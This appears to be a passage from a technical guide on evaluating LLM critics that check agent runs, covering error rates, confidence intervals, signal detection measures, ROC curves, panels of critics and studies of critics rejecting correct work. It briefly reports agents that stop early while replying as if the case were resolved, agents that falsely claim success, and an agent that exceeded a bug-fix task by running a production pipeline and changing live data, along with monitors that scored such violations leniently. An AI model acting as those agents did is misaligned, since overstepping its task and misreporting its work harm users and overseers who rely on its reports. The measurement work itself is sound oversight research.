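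Injected faults may not resemble the faults agents make. Mohammadi also had Qwen2.5 14B act as the agent in 60 runs. The hand-written rules and a check of the outcome found 13 faulty runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking critic caught only 6 of these, although it had caught 44 of the 50 injected early stops in the same October tests. In the seven runs it missed, the agent looked up the order and then sent a reply that read like a resolution. The injected early stops all ended with a message that the agent was still looking into the case, which is much easier to notice.

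A high catch rate on injected faults is therefore weak evidence that a critic will have a low FPR in use. The paired test is better for finding out which kinds of fault a critic can detect at all. Estimating the FPR requires failed runs from the agent that the critic will judge.

### What counts as correct

The label also depends on whether a correct run only has to reach the right result or must also reach it in the right way. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined successful runs on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which agents change airline bookings and retail orders. They counted a run as procedurally sound only if the agent obeyed the company's policy, described the policy and the data accurately, did what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one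 requirement, depending on the agent and the type of task. GPT-5 had the lowest share and Mistral-Large-3 the highest.

A critic's measured rates can depend heavily on how a correct run is defined. Out of every 100 retail runs by Mistral-Large-3, 68 passed the benchmark, but only 16 passed and also followed the procedure. Suppose a critic accepts exactly the 68 runs that passed. If a run only needs the right result to be correct, the critic's TPR is 100% and its FPR is 0%. If it must also follow the procedure, the critic wrongly accepts 52 of the 84 incorrect runs, an FPR of 62%. A critic that accepts only the 16 runs that meet both requirements would be perfect under the procedural definition, but would have a TPR of 24% under the benchmark's definition.

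Procedural labels are harder to get right. Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 to find the violations, although GPT-5 was also one of the three agents. They read all 131 successful airline runs in which it reported a violation and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them, depending on the agent. They didn't report a similar check of the runs that GPT-5 passed, so the true share of unsound successes could be higher. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* reports that its automated verifier agreed with people less about the process than about the outcome, and attributes this to process judgments being more subjective.

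A team that cares about both the result and the procedure can have the expert label each one separately. This adds some work, but the expert has to read the log anyway, and the team can then score the same verdicts against either label.

### Runs of both kinds, and separate tasks for scoring

The TPR estimate uses only the correct runs in the set, and the FPR estimate uses only the failed ones, so adding failed runs doesn't make the TPR estimate more precise. A random sample may contain very few runs of one kind, especially when the agent is very good or very bad at the task.

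Having too few runs of one kind in the training data can also teach a critic to give the same verdict every time. Nebius' *Reasoning critics enable better parallel search for software engineering agents* describes training a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to judge whether an agent's patch resolved a software issue. The model earned a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Failed runs greatly outnumbered correct ones in the training data, and the model quickly learned to answer "BAD" every time, regardless of its own reasoning. The problem went away when the researchers used equal numbers of correct and failed runs.

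A critic that judges every run a failure would have high accuracy on a set of mostly failed runs. Measuring both rates would expose the problem, because its TPR and FPR would both be 0.

An evaluator can collect extra runs of the rarer kind without biasing the two rates, provided the runs of each kind are still typical of their kind. If the extra failures are all obvious crashes, for example, the measured FPR will be too low. The evaluator also needs the agent's base rate to calculate the share of rejections that are wrong, and has to estimate it from a separate random sample of the agent's runs because the balanced set no longer reflects it.

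AgentHorizon gets more than one label from each expensive run. Its tasks come in pairs that differ in one small detail, so a run that correctly completes one task counts as a failure at the other. The benchmark has 850 failed cases and 523 correct ones, all from 850 recorded runs. But these failures are competent work on the wrong task, so a critic's results on them are weak evidence of how well it handles crashes or false claims of success.

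The tasks used to write the critic's prompt must not also be used to score it. The CVE-Genie selection test seems not to have kept the two separate. The logs need to be split by task rather than by run, because several agents may have attempted the same task and made the same mistake. Lù and colleagues split AgentRewardBench this way, with 51 tasks for development and 300 for testing. Nebius likewise trained and evaluated its critics on different software issues. If faults are injected, all the faulty copies of a run belong on the same side of the split as the original.

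Choosing the best of several critics also inflates the winner's score. If five critics all have a true TPR of 80% and make independent errors, the best of them will score about 88% on average in a test on 30 correct runs. Critics often fail on the same logs, which makes the effect smaller, but the evaluator still needs fresh logs to estimate the winner's TPR fairly.

### A confidence interval for each rate

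A rate measured on a small set of logs can be far from the true rate. For example, the CVE-Genie selection test had 13 correct exploits. If a critic accepted 12 of 13 correct runs, its measured TPR would be 92%, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates that fit this result reasonably well) would run from 67% to 99%.

This is a Wilson interval, the method that Dong and colleagues used in their audit. For a measured rate *p* from *n* logs, its two ends are:

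(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 78% to 107% here, which is impossible. The Clopper–Pearson method, which Mohammadi used for rates of exactly 0 or 1, is more cautious and gives 64% to 99.8%. The Wilson interval narrows slowly as the number of logs grows:

| Correct runs accepted | Measured TPR | 95% interval |
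|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 27 of 30 | 90% | 74% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 270 of 300 | 90% | 86% to 93% |

The same formula works for the FPR, with failed runs in place of correct ones. J depends on both rates, so the smaller group limits how precisely an evaluator can measure it. For a critic with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20%, 100 correct runs and 100 failed ones give a margin of error of about 0.10 around the J of 0.70. If the same 200 runs were split into 180 correct and 20 failed, the margin would be about 0.18.

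These formulas assume that the logs are independent, but ten runs of the same task are not, because one error about the task may make the critic misjudge all ten. Ghafouri therefore resampled whole tasks. A program drew 162 tasks at random from the original 162, allowing repeats, and recalculated the results using all the runs of each drawn task. It did this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results formed the interval.

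### What zero errors in 100 runs can establish

In trajectory-judge, the step-checking critic rejected none of the 100 clean runs, but its actual false rejection rate could still be as high as 3.6%, the upper end of a 95% interval. At that rate, the chance of seeing no false rejections in 100 runs would be 0.964^100, or about 2.5%, which is the usual cut-off for that end of the interval.

Even a 3.6% false rejection rate can greatly reduce precision when faults are rare. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 runs are faulty. The critic catches 86% of the 500 faulty runs, or about 428. If it also rejects 3.6% of the 9,500 clean runs, that adds about 344 false rejections. Only 428 of its 772 rejections are then correct, a precision of 0.55. If it never rejected clean runs, the precision would be 1. With only 100 clean runs in the test, we can't tell these two cases apart.

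At this fault rate, at least 90% of the rejections will be correct only if the false rejection rate is at most 0.5%. To be confident that it is, a team would need to see no false rejections in about 735 clean runs.

### Comparing two critics on the same logs

When two critics judge the same logs, their separate confidence intervals can overlap even when one critic is better. Both critics may get the easy logs right and the hard ones wrong, so only the logs on which they disagree show which is better.

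McNemar's test uses only those logs. If the critics were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be. Suppose that critic A accepts 54 of 60 correct runs (90%) and critic B accepts 47 (78%). Their intervals, 80% to 95% and 66% to 87%, overlap. The result of the test depends on how the verdicts line up:

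| | Only A accepts | Only B accepts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few disagreements | 8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Many disagreements | 12 | 5 | 0.14 |

In both cases, A accepts seven more correct runs than B. An eight-to-one split in their disagreements would be unusual if the critics were equally good, but a 12-to-five split could easily be chance. An evaluator therefore has to keep each critic's verdict on every log, because the totals don't show how the disagreements split.

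Evaluators should run the test separately on the correct runs and the failed runs. A stricter critic may reject more of both, and a single test of overall accuracy would mix its gains on failed runs with its losses on correct ones. With very few logs, the test can rarely detect a difference. Even if every disagreement favours the same critic, the p-value falls below 0.05 only when there are at least six disagreements, which is almost half of a set of 13 correct exploits.

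Comparing many critics, such as five critics in ten pairs, raises the chance that at least one difference will look real by luck. Mohammadi and Ghafouri both used the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. Like the simple intervals, McNemar's test assumes independent logs, so a set with many runs per task needs resampling by task instead.

### Verdicts that change between runs

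The same critic can give different verdicts on the same log, either because language models use random sampling to generate text or because the software that runs the model has changed. Mohammadi repeated the August tests in October with the same model, prompt and settings, and with random sampling turned off. Only the software that ran the model was newer. The critic that saw only the request and reply changed its verdict on 111 of the 400 runs, and its rejections of clean runs fell from 33 to 23. The step-checking critic changed only eight verdicts.

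An evaluator can measure this instability by running the critic on each log several times. Nebius, for example, ran its critics ten times on each log and averaged the verdicts. If a critic accepts a correct run in seven of ten attempts, the run counts as 0.7 in the TPR instead of 0 or 1. The average over all correct runs estimates the TPR of a pipeline that asks for one verdict per log. If the pipeline will use a majority vote, the evaluator should score the majority verdict for each log instead.

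Repeated verdicts on the same log don't replace additional logs. If a critic judges 13 correct runs ten times each, the sample size is still 13, and treating it as 130 would make the confidence interval far too narrow. The evaluator should first average the verdicts for each log, then calculate the interval by resampling logs or tasks.

Repetition also doesn't correct an error that the critic makes every time. In trajectory-judge, a majority vote of three runs took about 30 seconds per log, compared with 10 seconds for a single run, and didn't measurably improve the results. The vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases all three runs had accepted the log.

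## Separating a critic's ability from its strictness

A critic that rejects a lot of correct work may be bad at telling correct work from failed work, or it may be good at this but reject on the slightest doubt. If its ability is poor, the team needs to use a stronger model or give the critic more information. If it is only too strict, a different cut-off may be enough. CVE-Genie passed over o3 as the exploit critic because it was too strict, but a low TPR alone doesn't show whether a critic lacks ability.

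Factories have the same problem with human inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items towards the end of a shift. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) says the usual reason is that inspectors become less willing to call an item faulty. Remedies for this would fail if the inspectors had instead become worse at seeing faults.

### Evidence and a threshold

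Signal detection theory separates ability from strictness. It assumes that a critic gathers evidence that a run failed, and rejects the run if the evidence exceeds a threshold. Failed runs produce more evidence than correct runs on average, but some failed runs look clean and some correct ones look suspicious, so any threshold set where the two groups overlap causes some errors. Lowering the threshold makes the critic reject more failed runs and more correct ones.

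Ability is measured by the sensitivity, d′, which is the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. Strictness is measured by the criterion, c, which is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages.

An evaluator can calculate both from two rates. Let h be the rate at which the critic rejects failed work (1 − FPR), and f the rate at which it rejects correct work (1 − TPR). The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.05) is −1.645. Then:

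- d′ = z(h) − z(f)
- c = −½[z(h) + z(f)]

A critic with a d′ of 0 rejects correct and failed work equally often. A positive c means the critic is lenient and needs a lot of evidence before it rejects, while a negative c means it is strict.

The sign of c depends on which verdict a study counts as positive. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the same formulas to language models that decide whether to act, calls a positive c conservative. When rejection is the positive verdict, a conservative critic is reluctant to reject, and so lenient towards the agent. Chen and colleagues, who study whether longer logs shift c, also use negative values for a critic that rejects readily. If a study counts acceptance as positive instead, c has the opposite sign, while d′ stays the same.

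### Two critics with the same ability

Here are two invented critics:

| | TPR | FPR | h | f | J | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient critic | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 1.90 | +0.70 |
| Strict critic | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 1.90 | −0.70 |

For the lenient critic, z(h) is 0.253 and z(f) is −1.645. Their difference, d′, is 1.898, and minus half their sum, c, is 0.696. For the strict critic, z(h) is 1.645 and z(f) is −0.253, so d′ is the same and c is −0.696. According to the theory, the critics differ only in strictness, and either could match the other by moving its threshold. Which one suits a pipeline depends on the base rate and on how harmful each type of error is.

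The critics also have the same J, but only because their thresholds are equally far from the midpoint. With its threshold at the midpoint, the lenient critic would have a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.17, so its J would rise from 0.55 to 0.66 with no change in ability.

Balanced accuracy also mixes ability with strictness. An article in the OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, compares two people in a memory test. One correctly recognises 84% of the faces shown earlier and wrongly recognises 16% of the new ones. For the other, the figures are 98% and 50%. Both have a d′ of 2, but their balanced accuracies are 84% and 74%, because the second person calls faces "old" much more readily.

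J is still useful if the team can't change the critic's strictness. If the team can change it, d′ is a better guide to how well the critic could perform.

A measured example comes from Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*. They asked three open models to check step-by-step solutions to maths problems. In some runs, the model's context already contained an exchange in which it had checked a different solution and responded to a request to repair it. This made the models reject less. The rates for Ministral-3-14B were:

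| | Wrong solutions rejected | Correct solutions rejected | J | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier exchange | 96.9% | 69.1% | 0.28 | 1.37 | −1.18 |
| Earlier check and repair | 95.7% | 62.6% | 0.33 | 1.40 | −1.02 |

The model's d′ hardly changed, so nearly all of the improvement came from less strictness. Someone who tracked only the false rejections, or only J, would wrongly conclude that the model had become a better checker. In all 15 combinations of the three models and five prompt wordings, c moved towards leniency, and no change in d′ was statistically significant. A small gain in d′ is still possible, because the estimated change was positive in 13 of the 15.

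### How precisely a test can measure d′ and c

The standard error of d′ is twice that of c, because d′ is the difference between two z-values and c is half their sum. If the lenient critic's rates came from 100 correct and 100 failed logs, its d′ would be 1.90 ± 0.48 and its c would be 0.70 ± 0.24. Showing that one critic is stricter than another therefore often takes far fewer logs than showing that one is better.

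A rate of exactly 0 or 1 also makes z infinite. A common fix is to add half a count to the empty cell, as *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a psychology study of how mental imagery affects perception, does. The result then depends heavily on the number of logs. In Mohammadi's test, the step-checking Qwen2.5 14B critic caught 86% of the faults and rejected none of the 100 clean runs. Its corrected d′ is about 3.6, but would be about 4.4 if it had rejected none of 1,000 clean runs. For such critics, it is better to report the two rates and their intervals than to rank them by d′.

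The Llama 3.1 8B critic in that test rejected all of the clean runs and 99% of the faulty ones. The same calculation gives it a d′ of about −0.25 and a c of about −2.5. The small negative d′ comes mostly from the correction. This critic is extremely strict and shows no ability to tell faulty runs from clean ones, so a different threshold wouldn't make it useful.

### Scores, cut-offs and the ROC curve

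A critic that only accepts or rejects logs has a hidden threshold. If it gives each log a score instead, the team can choose the threshold. In the invented example below, a critic scored 1,000 correct and 1,000 failed logs by the severity of the worst fault in each, from 1 (none) to 5 (severe).

| Severity score | Correct runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 50 |
| 2 | 229 | 121 |
| 3 | 121 | 229 |
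| 4 | 43 | 309 |
| 5 | 7 | 291 |

A pipeline could accept only runs that score 1, or also accept higher scores. Each choice gives a different operating point:

| Scores accepted | TPR | FPR | J | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | −0.70 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 | +0.70 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.28 | +1.50 |

This critic has the strict critic's rates if it accepts only a score of 1, and the lenient critic's rates if it accepts scores up to 3. Its d′ is 1.90 at every cut-off. A team that wants to accept at most 20% of failed work, for example, would accept scores of 1 and 2. The team should choose the cut-off using its development logs and measure the critic's rates on separate logs.

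A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR at every cut-off. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the critic rejects everything, to the top right corner, where it accepts everything. The curve of a critic with no ability follows the diagonal, and a better critic's curve bends towards the top left. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, a scale with r ratings gives r − 1 points on the curve, so five ratings give four points.

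The area under this curve, the AUROC, measures ability across all cut-offs. It equals the probability that the critic gives a random correct run a better score than a random failed one, if ties count as half. Straight lines through the points in the example give an AUROC of 0.90, and a smooth curve for a d′ of 1.90 gives 0.91. An AUROC calculated from accept-or-reject verdicts is less informative because the curve has only one point between the corners, which makes the area equal to the balanced accuracy. The two invented critics would get 0.78 each, even though the scores behind their verdicts could give 0.90.

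The AUROC also covers cut-offs that nobody would use, such as those that accept most failed work. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) adds that two models with the same AUROC can have very different criteria. A team therefore also needs the TPR and FPR at its chosen cut-off.

### Changing strictness through the prompt

Developers often try to adjust strictness by rewording the prompt. Overton, in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, added three lines that told gpt-oss 120b to be a harsh but fair evaluator of other models' explanations. The scores it gave fell, most sharply for the coherence of its own explanations, which dropped from 4.86 to 3.63 out of 5. The test had no correct scores to compare with, so the change could reflect strictness, ability or both.

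The effect of such instructions also varies between models. When Mazaheri and Mazaheri told their models to be as lenient as possible, the false rejection rate fell by 13.9 percentage points for Ministral-3-14B, 4.1 points for Qwen3.6-27B and 1.8 points for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, though this last drop could have been due to chance. Two Gemma 4 models did not respond to either lenient or strict instructions. A numerical cut-off is easier to control than instructions, and a team can change it later without running the critic again.

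Changing the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model samples its words, also affects more than strictness. Cacioli tested whether it would shift only the criterion when Llama 3 8B, with and without instruction tuning, and Mistral 7B answered factual questions. The test used the average log-probability a model assigned to the words in its answer as evidence that the answer was right. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 shifted the criterion, but it also raised the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.15, and the models gave fewer correct answers. Moving a cut-off leaves the critic's output unchanged, unlike raising the temperature, which changes the answers themselves.

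### When d′ changes with strictness

A critic's d′ stays the same at every threshold only if its evidence follows a normal distribution for both correct and failed work, with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal spread particularly doubtful. An evaluator can't test it with accept-or-reject verdicts, but can with scores, by plotting z(h) against z(f) for each cut-off. If the spreads are equal, the points lie on a line with a slope of 1.

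In Cacioli's tests, the slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and temperature, and usually between 0.5 and 0.65 for the instruction-tuned models. Critics that read logs may behave differently. But if the lenient critic had a slope of 0.6 and became strict enough to reject 40% of correct work, it would catch 86% of failed work, compared with the strict critic's 95%. Its calculated d′ would fall from 1.90 to 1.34, although its ability hadn't changed.

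A measure called d_a corrects for this by using the slope, s:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(h) − s × z(f)]

In the example with a slope of 0.6, d_a is 1.50 at both settings. (Cacioli's paper prints the formula with s in front of z(h), which doesn't fit its own definition of s.)

Even d_a can mislead if the evidence isn't normally distributed. Cacioli found that Mistral 7B had a higher d_a than the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B at a temperature of 1 (1.97 against 1.39) and concluded that Mistral was the better discriminator. But Mistral had the lower AUROC (0.71 against 0.77), and its d_a fell to between 1.45 and 1.59 when Cacioli grouped the scores differently. When a critic gives scores, AUROC is the safer comparison because it doesn't assume any particular distribution.

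### One cut-off for several models

Different models use the same scale differently. *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (July 2026) reports a test in which 16 models scored 2,904 runs of coding agents. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, took real coding sessions and had an LLM insert a failure into each, such as an exposed password or an unwanted deletion. The models read the full run and used a written rubric to score the failure from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm).

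Gemini 2.5 Flash often gave violations high scores regardless of context. Claude models often identified a violation correctly but gave it a low score, especially if the work looked local or internal. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were less lenient in this way. In one of Apollo Research's two example runs, an agent that was only supposed to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production pipeline and changed live data. In the other, an agent saved a website token to a file, but the token was of a kind meant to be public. The last column of the table, calculated from the scores, shows which cut-offs would reject the production run and accept the token run if the pipeline rejects every score at or above the cut-off.

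| Model | Production run (reference score 8) | Public token (reference score 2) | Cut-offs that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 or 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | 2 to 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 | 2 to 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 | 6 or 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 | None |

No single cut-off works for both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. Opus 4.8 would accept the production run at a cut-off of 7, and GPT-5.4 would reject the harmless token at a cut-off of 5. Each model separates the two runs at its own cut-off, so they differ here in strictness. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 gave both runs the same score, so no cut-off can separate the runs for those models. Two runs are weak evidence of a model's overall ability, but they show why a team needs to set the cut-off separately for each model. The team also needs to set it again when a provider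 releases a new version, since Sonnet 5 scored the production run three points higher than Sonnet 4.6 did.

Apollo Research used two measures that partly separate ability from strictness. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well a model orders the runs, so it wouldn't change if the model scored every run one point higher. The mean absolute error measures how far the model's scores are from the reference scores, so a consistently harsh model does badly on it. Opus 4.8 had the best rank correlation, 0.90. A team that only wants people to review the 50 worst runs needs a good ranking but no cut-off score. But a team that always rejects the same share of runs will reject more correct work when the agent improves and accept more failed work when the agent gets worse.

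The reference scores also came from language models, which knew what failure had been inserted. The researchers agreed with the scores in 99 of the 100 cases they checked by hand, but a shared bias could still favour some models. The test shows that severity differs between models, but it doesn't show how much a shared cut-off would change the error rates, because the researchers didn't report TPR or FPR at any cut-off.

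### Panels of critics

A team can also reduce false acceptances by asking several critics and accepting the work only if all of them accept. If their errors are independent, the panel's TPR and FPR are the products of its members' rates. For copies of the lenient critic with independent errors, the results are:

| Critics that must all accept | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
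| 2 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

One critic's J cannot exceed 0.66 at any cut-off, but two independent critics together reach 0.74. Each critic contributes new evidence, so d′ rises from 1.90 for one critic to 2.29 for two and 2.59 for three. The panel also becomes stricter with each added critic. J peaks at three critics because a fourth lowers the TPR slightly more than the FPR.

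The voting rule has to suit the critics' strictness. If two copies of the strict critic must both accept, the TPR falls to 0.36. If one acceptance is enough, the pair has a TPR of 0.84 and an FPR of 0.10. With three lenient critics and a majority vote, the FPR only falls from 0.40 to 0.35.

Stanislaw and Todorov describe how radiologists learned to examine all X-rays first with a low threshold for flagging a problem, and then to re-examine the flagged ones with a higher threshold. Similarly, in an agent pipeline, a strict critic could read every log and a more lenient one could read only the logs that the first rejected, which would make the second critic much cheaper to run.

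### When critics make the same mistakes

These calculations fail if the critics make the same mistakes. If two lenient critics always gave the same verdict, the pair would still have an FPR of 0.40. If their verdicts on failed work had a correlation of 0.5, the FPR would be 0.28, not 0.16.

*Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) tested panels of critics that had to be unanimous. Six open models, including gpt-oss 120b and Gemma 3 27B, wrote 492 SQL queries for 82 tasks. The same six models then judged the queries in every possible panel. A query counted as correct only if it returned the same results as a human-written query on ten different databases.

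The best single critics had a J just under 0.4. Some critics accepted almost every correct query but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Pairs and groups of three were only slightly better. The best of them accepted nearly all correct queries and a little under 60% of the wrong ones. If errors were independent, two critics that each accepted 60% of wrong queries would both accept only 36% of them, and three would all accept only 22%. Panels of four or five accepted few wrong queries, but they also rejected many more correct ones.

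The small gain from a second and third critic suggests that the critics often accepted the same wrong queries. Ullah and Serwadda note that critics' errors can be correlated, but don't report how often the errors overlapped. The critics may have made the same mistakes because each was given the task, the database structure and the query, but not the query's results. If an error in a query is hard to find without the results, adding critics with the same information won't help much.

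Models from the same company also tend to share errors. Apollo Research compared how far each model's scores were from the reference scores on each run. These errors correlated at up to 0.78 between Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, while Gemini models showed no such pattern. Mistakes in the reference scores could cause some of this correlation, because they would make every model appear wrong in the same direction, but they wouldn't explain why the errors were so similar within the Claude and GPT families.

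Averaging the scores of different models worked better in that test than asking one model several times. Different models' biases can partly offset each other, while repetition only reduces one model's random variation. The best group of three, with one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had a rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.90 for Opus 4.8 alone. This small gain is probably an overestimate, because the researchers chose the best groups and measured them on the same runs.

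### Repeated calls to the same critic

Calling a critic several times and accepting work only if every call approves it makes the critic stricter, so it rejects more good work as well as more bad work. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound that includes both effects. The paper's system generates k candidate solutions, checks each one with m critic calls and discards any candidate rejected even once. It then compares the survivors in pairs, with r votes per pair, and picks the one that wins the most comparisons.

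Suppose that each critic call rejects a good candidate with probability at most γ and a bad one with probability at least β. Suppose also that each vote prefers a good candidate to a bad one with probability at least ½ + σ. The probability that the system fails to select a good candidate is then at most:

ε + mγ + k²(1 − β)^m e^(−2rσ²)

Here ε is the probability that none of the k candidates is good. The second term covers the loss of good candidates. Each call rejects a given good candidate with probability at most γ, so the chance that any of the m calls rejects it is at most mγ. The third term covers bad candidates that survive. A bad candidate passes all m calls with probability at most (1 − β)^m, which shrinks exponentially as m grows, and the comparisons reduce the risk further.

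For the lenient critic, γ is 0.05 and β is 0.60:

| Critic calls (m) | Bound on losing a good candidate (mγ) | Bound on a bad candidate surviving, (1 − β)^m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 2 | 10% | 16% |
| 3 | 15% | 6% |
| 5 | 25% | 1% |

The bound on good candidates holds even if the calls are not independent, but the bound on bad ones requires independence. Repeated calls to the same model are often not independent. In Mohammadi's three-run vote, for example, the runs often made the same mistake. Each extra call still gives the critic another chance to reject correct work.

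Sunkaraneni and colleagues also tested different gates on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software issues. GPT-5.4 nano wrote eight patches per issue, and five critic calls voted on each patch before the comparisons. The system solved 75.8% of the issues without a gate, 76.4% when it dropped only the patches with no votes in favour, and 76.0% when it required all five votes. These results fit the theory, but the difference between the two gates is only two issues, which is weak evidence that the stricter gate was worse.

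The test also makes a strict gate look less harmful than it would be in many pipelines. If the critics rejected all eight patches, the system still used the one with the most votes. It could also reject a correct patch and still succeed if another of the eight was correct. A pipeline that judges one run at a time has no other candidate, so each false rejection leads to a retry or a human review.

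## Why critics reject correct work

When an agent describes how carefully it checked its work, a critic can become more likely to reject that work, even if it is correct. Chen and colleagues found this in an experiment with restaurant recommendations. In one of the 19 tasks, a user wants the best French restaurant in Nashville, with low prices, good food and good service. The critic sees four restaurants, seven excerpts from customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation. The correct recommendation is Le Sel, which meets all three criteria. The incorrect one is Chateau West, which is too expensive, as an excerpt about an $80 meal shows. Every task had one correct recommendation and one that failed a single criterion, and the excerpts always included evidence of the failure.

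The researchers kept the recommendation and the excerpts the same and varied only the assistant's account of its work. The account had four levels:

- no account
- a concise account of four steps
- a detailed account, with a step for each criterion that declares it satisfied
- the detailed account plus an extra check, in which the assistant claims to have re-examined the very criterion that the wrong recommendation breaks

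They also ran every version with and without labels naming the restaurant each excerpt described. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, MiniMax M2.5, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-Next 80B judged each version three times, which gave 4,551 usable verdicts. The table shows the combined results for the versions without labels.

| Account of checking | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
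|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 1% | 0.80 | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 50% | 1% | 0.75 | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 60% | 0% | 0.70 | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed with extra check | 60% | 0% | 0.70 | 2.68 | −1.58 |

These critics became less accurate because they rejected more correct recommendations. They still caught over 99% of the errors at every level, even when the account was confident, and in 98% of those cases they named the criterion that the recommendation broke.

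The effect was much larger in some critics than in others. These are the false rejection rates of the three open models:

| Critic | No labels, no account | No labels, extra check | Labels, no account | Labels, extra check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

Without labels, the two Claude models rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, and these increases could be due to chance.

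Chen and colleagues conclude that the critics became stricter without becoming less able, because c fell while d′ stayed roughly level. The evidence that d′ stayed level is weak. At each level of detail, the critics judged about 285 wrong recommendations without labels. They missed four when there was no account and none when the account was detailed. If they had missed two at the detailed level, d′ would have been about 2.1, so a moderate loss of ability could easily have gone undetected. The change in strictness is better supported, because c would have fallen from −0.94 to −1.32 even with those two misses.

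### Missing labels and missing proof

Each critic had to give a reason for its verdict. Two language models sorted the 934 reasons given for false rejections, and two people who sorted a sample of 103 mostly agreed with them. The approximate counts are:

| Stated reason for rejecting a correct recommendation | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| The critic can't tell which restaurant a review describes | 360 | 0 |
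| No review confirms that the restaurant meets a criterion | 60 | 170 |
| A review seems to count against the restaurant | 170 | 160 |
| All false rejections, including a few other reasons | 592 | 342 |

Without labels, about 60% of the false rejections occurred because it was unclear which restaurant the evidence described. Adding labels eliminated this cause and cut the overall false rejection rate from 52% to 30%.

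But the total fell by only 250, not 360, because rejections for lack of proof almost tripled. Once the critics could match reviews to restaurants, they seem to have rejected some of the same recommendations for a different reason. They treated unproven recommendations as wrong. For example, a critic might reject a restaurant because no review mentioned its service, even though nothing suggested that the service was bad.

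These rejections also became more common as the account grew, even with labels. By one sorter's count, they rose from 3 to 15 for Qwen3-Next and from 11 to 22 for MiniMax. The researchers attribute this to longer accounts making more claims, so that a critic that tries to confirm each one finds more that it can't confirm. Length alone doesn't explain the result, because Qwen3-Next rejected slightly more correct recommendations with the detailed account (98%) than with the longer one that added a check (96%).

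### Confidence and the cost of a detailed account

Looking for low-confidence verdicts would not catch Qwen3-Next's false rejections. On a scale of 0 to 100, its average confidence was 94.4 when it wrongly rejected a correct recommendation and 94.9 when it accepted one. Gemma 3 was less confident when it was wrong (75.6 against 91.3), as was Opus 4.6 (66.1 against 79.8). Before sending those two critics' low-confidence rejections to a person, a team would need to check how confident they are when they correctly reject failed work.

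The detailed account did prevent a few false acceptances. For 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong, Chen and colleagues' rates imply that it would prevent 7 false acceptances and add 105 false rejections. The detailed account is worthwhile only if a false acceptance is at least 15 times as harmful as a false rejection. This threshold rises with the share of correct recommendations, and would be 60 times if 80% were correct. It is also very uncertain, because the 7 prevented errors are extrapolated from the four misses in the test.

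### How far the result applies to execution logs

The researchers wrote the accounts in this experiment from templates instead of using real logs. The accounts contained only the assistant's claims about what it had checked. An execution log also contains commands and their results, which can confirm or contradict such claims. A critic that reads "all tests pass" directly below test output that confirms it has less reason to be suspicious than one that sees only the claim.

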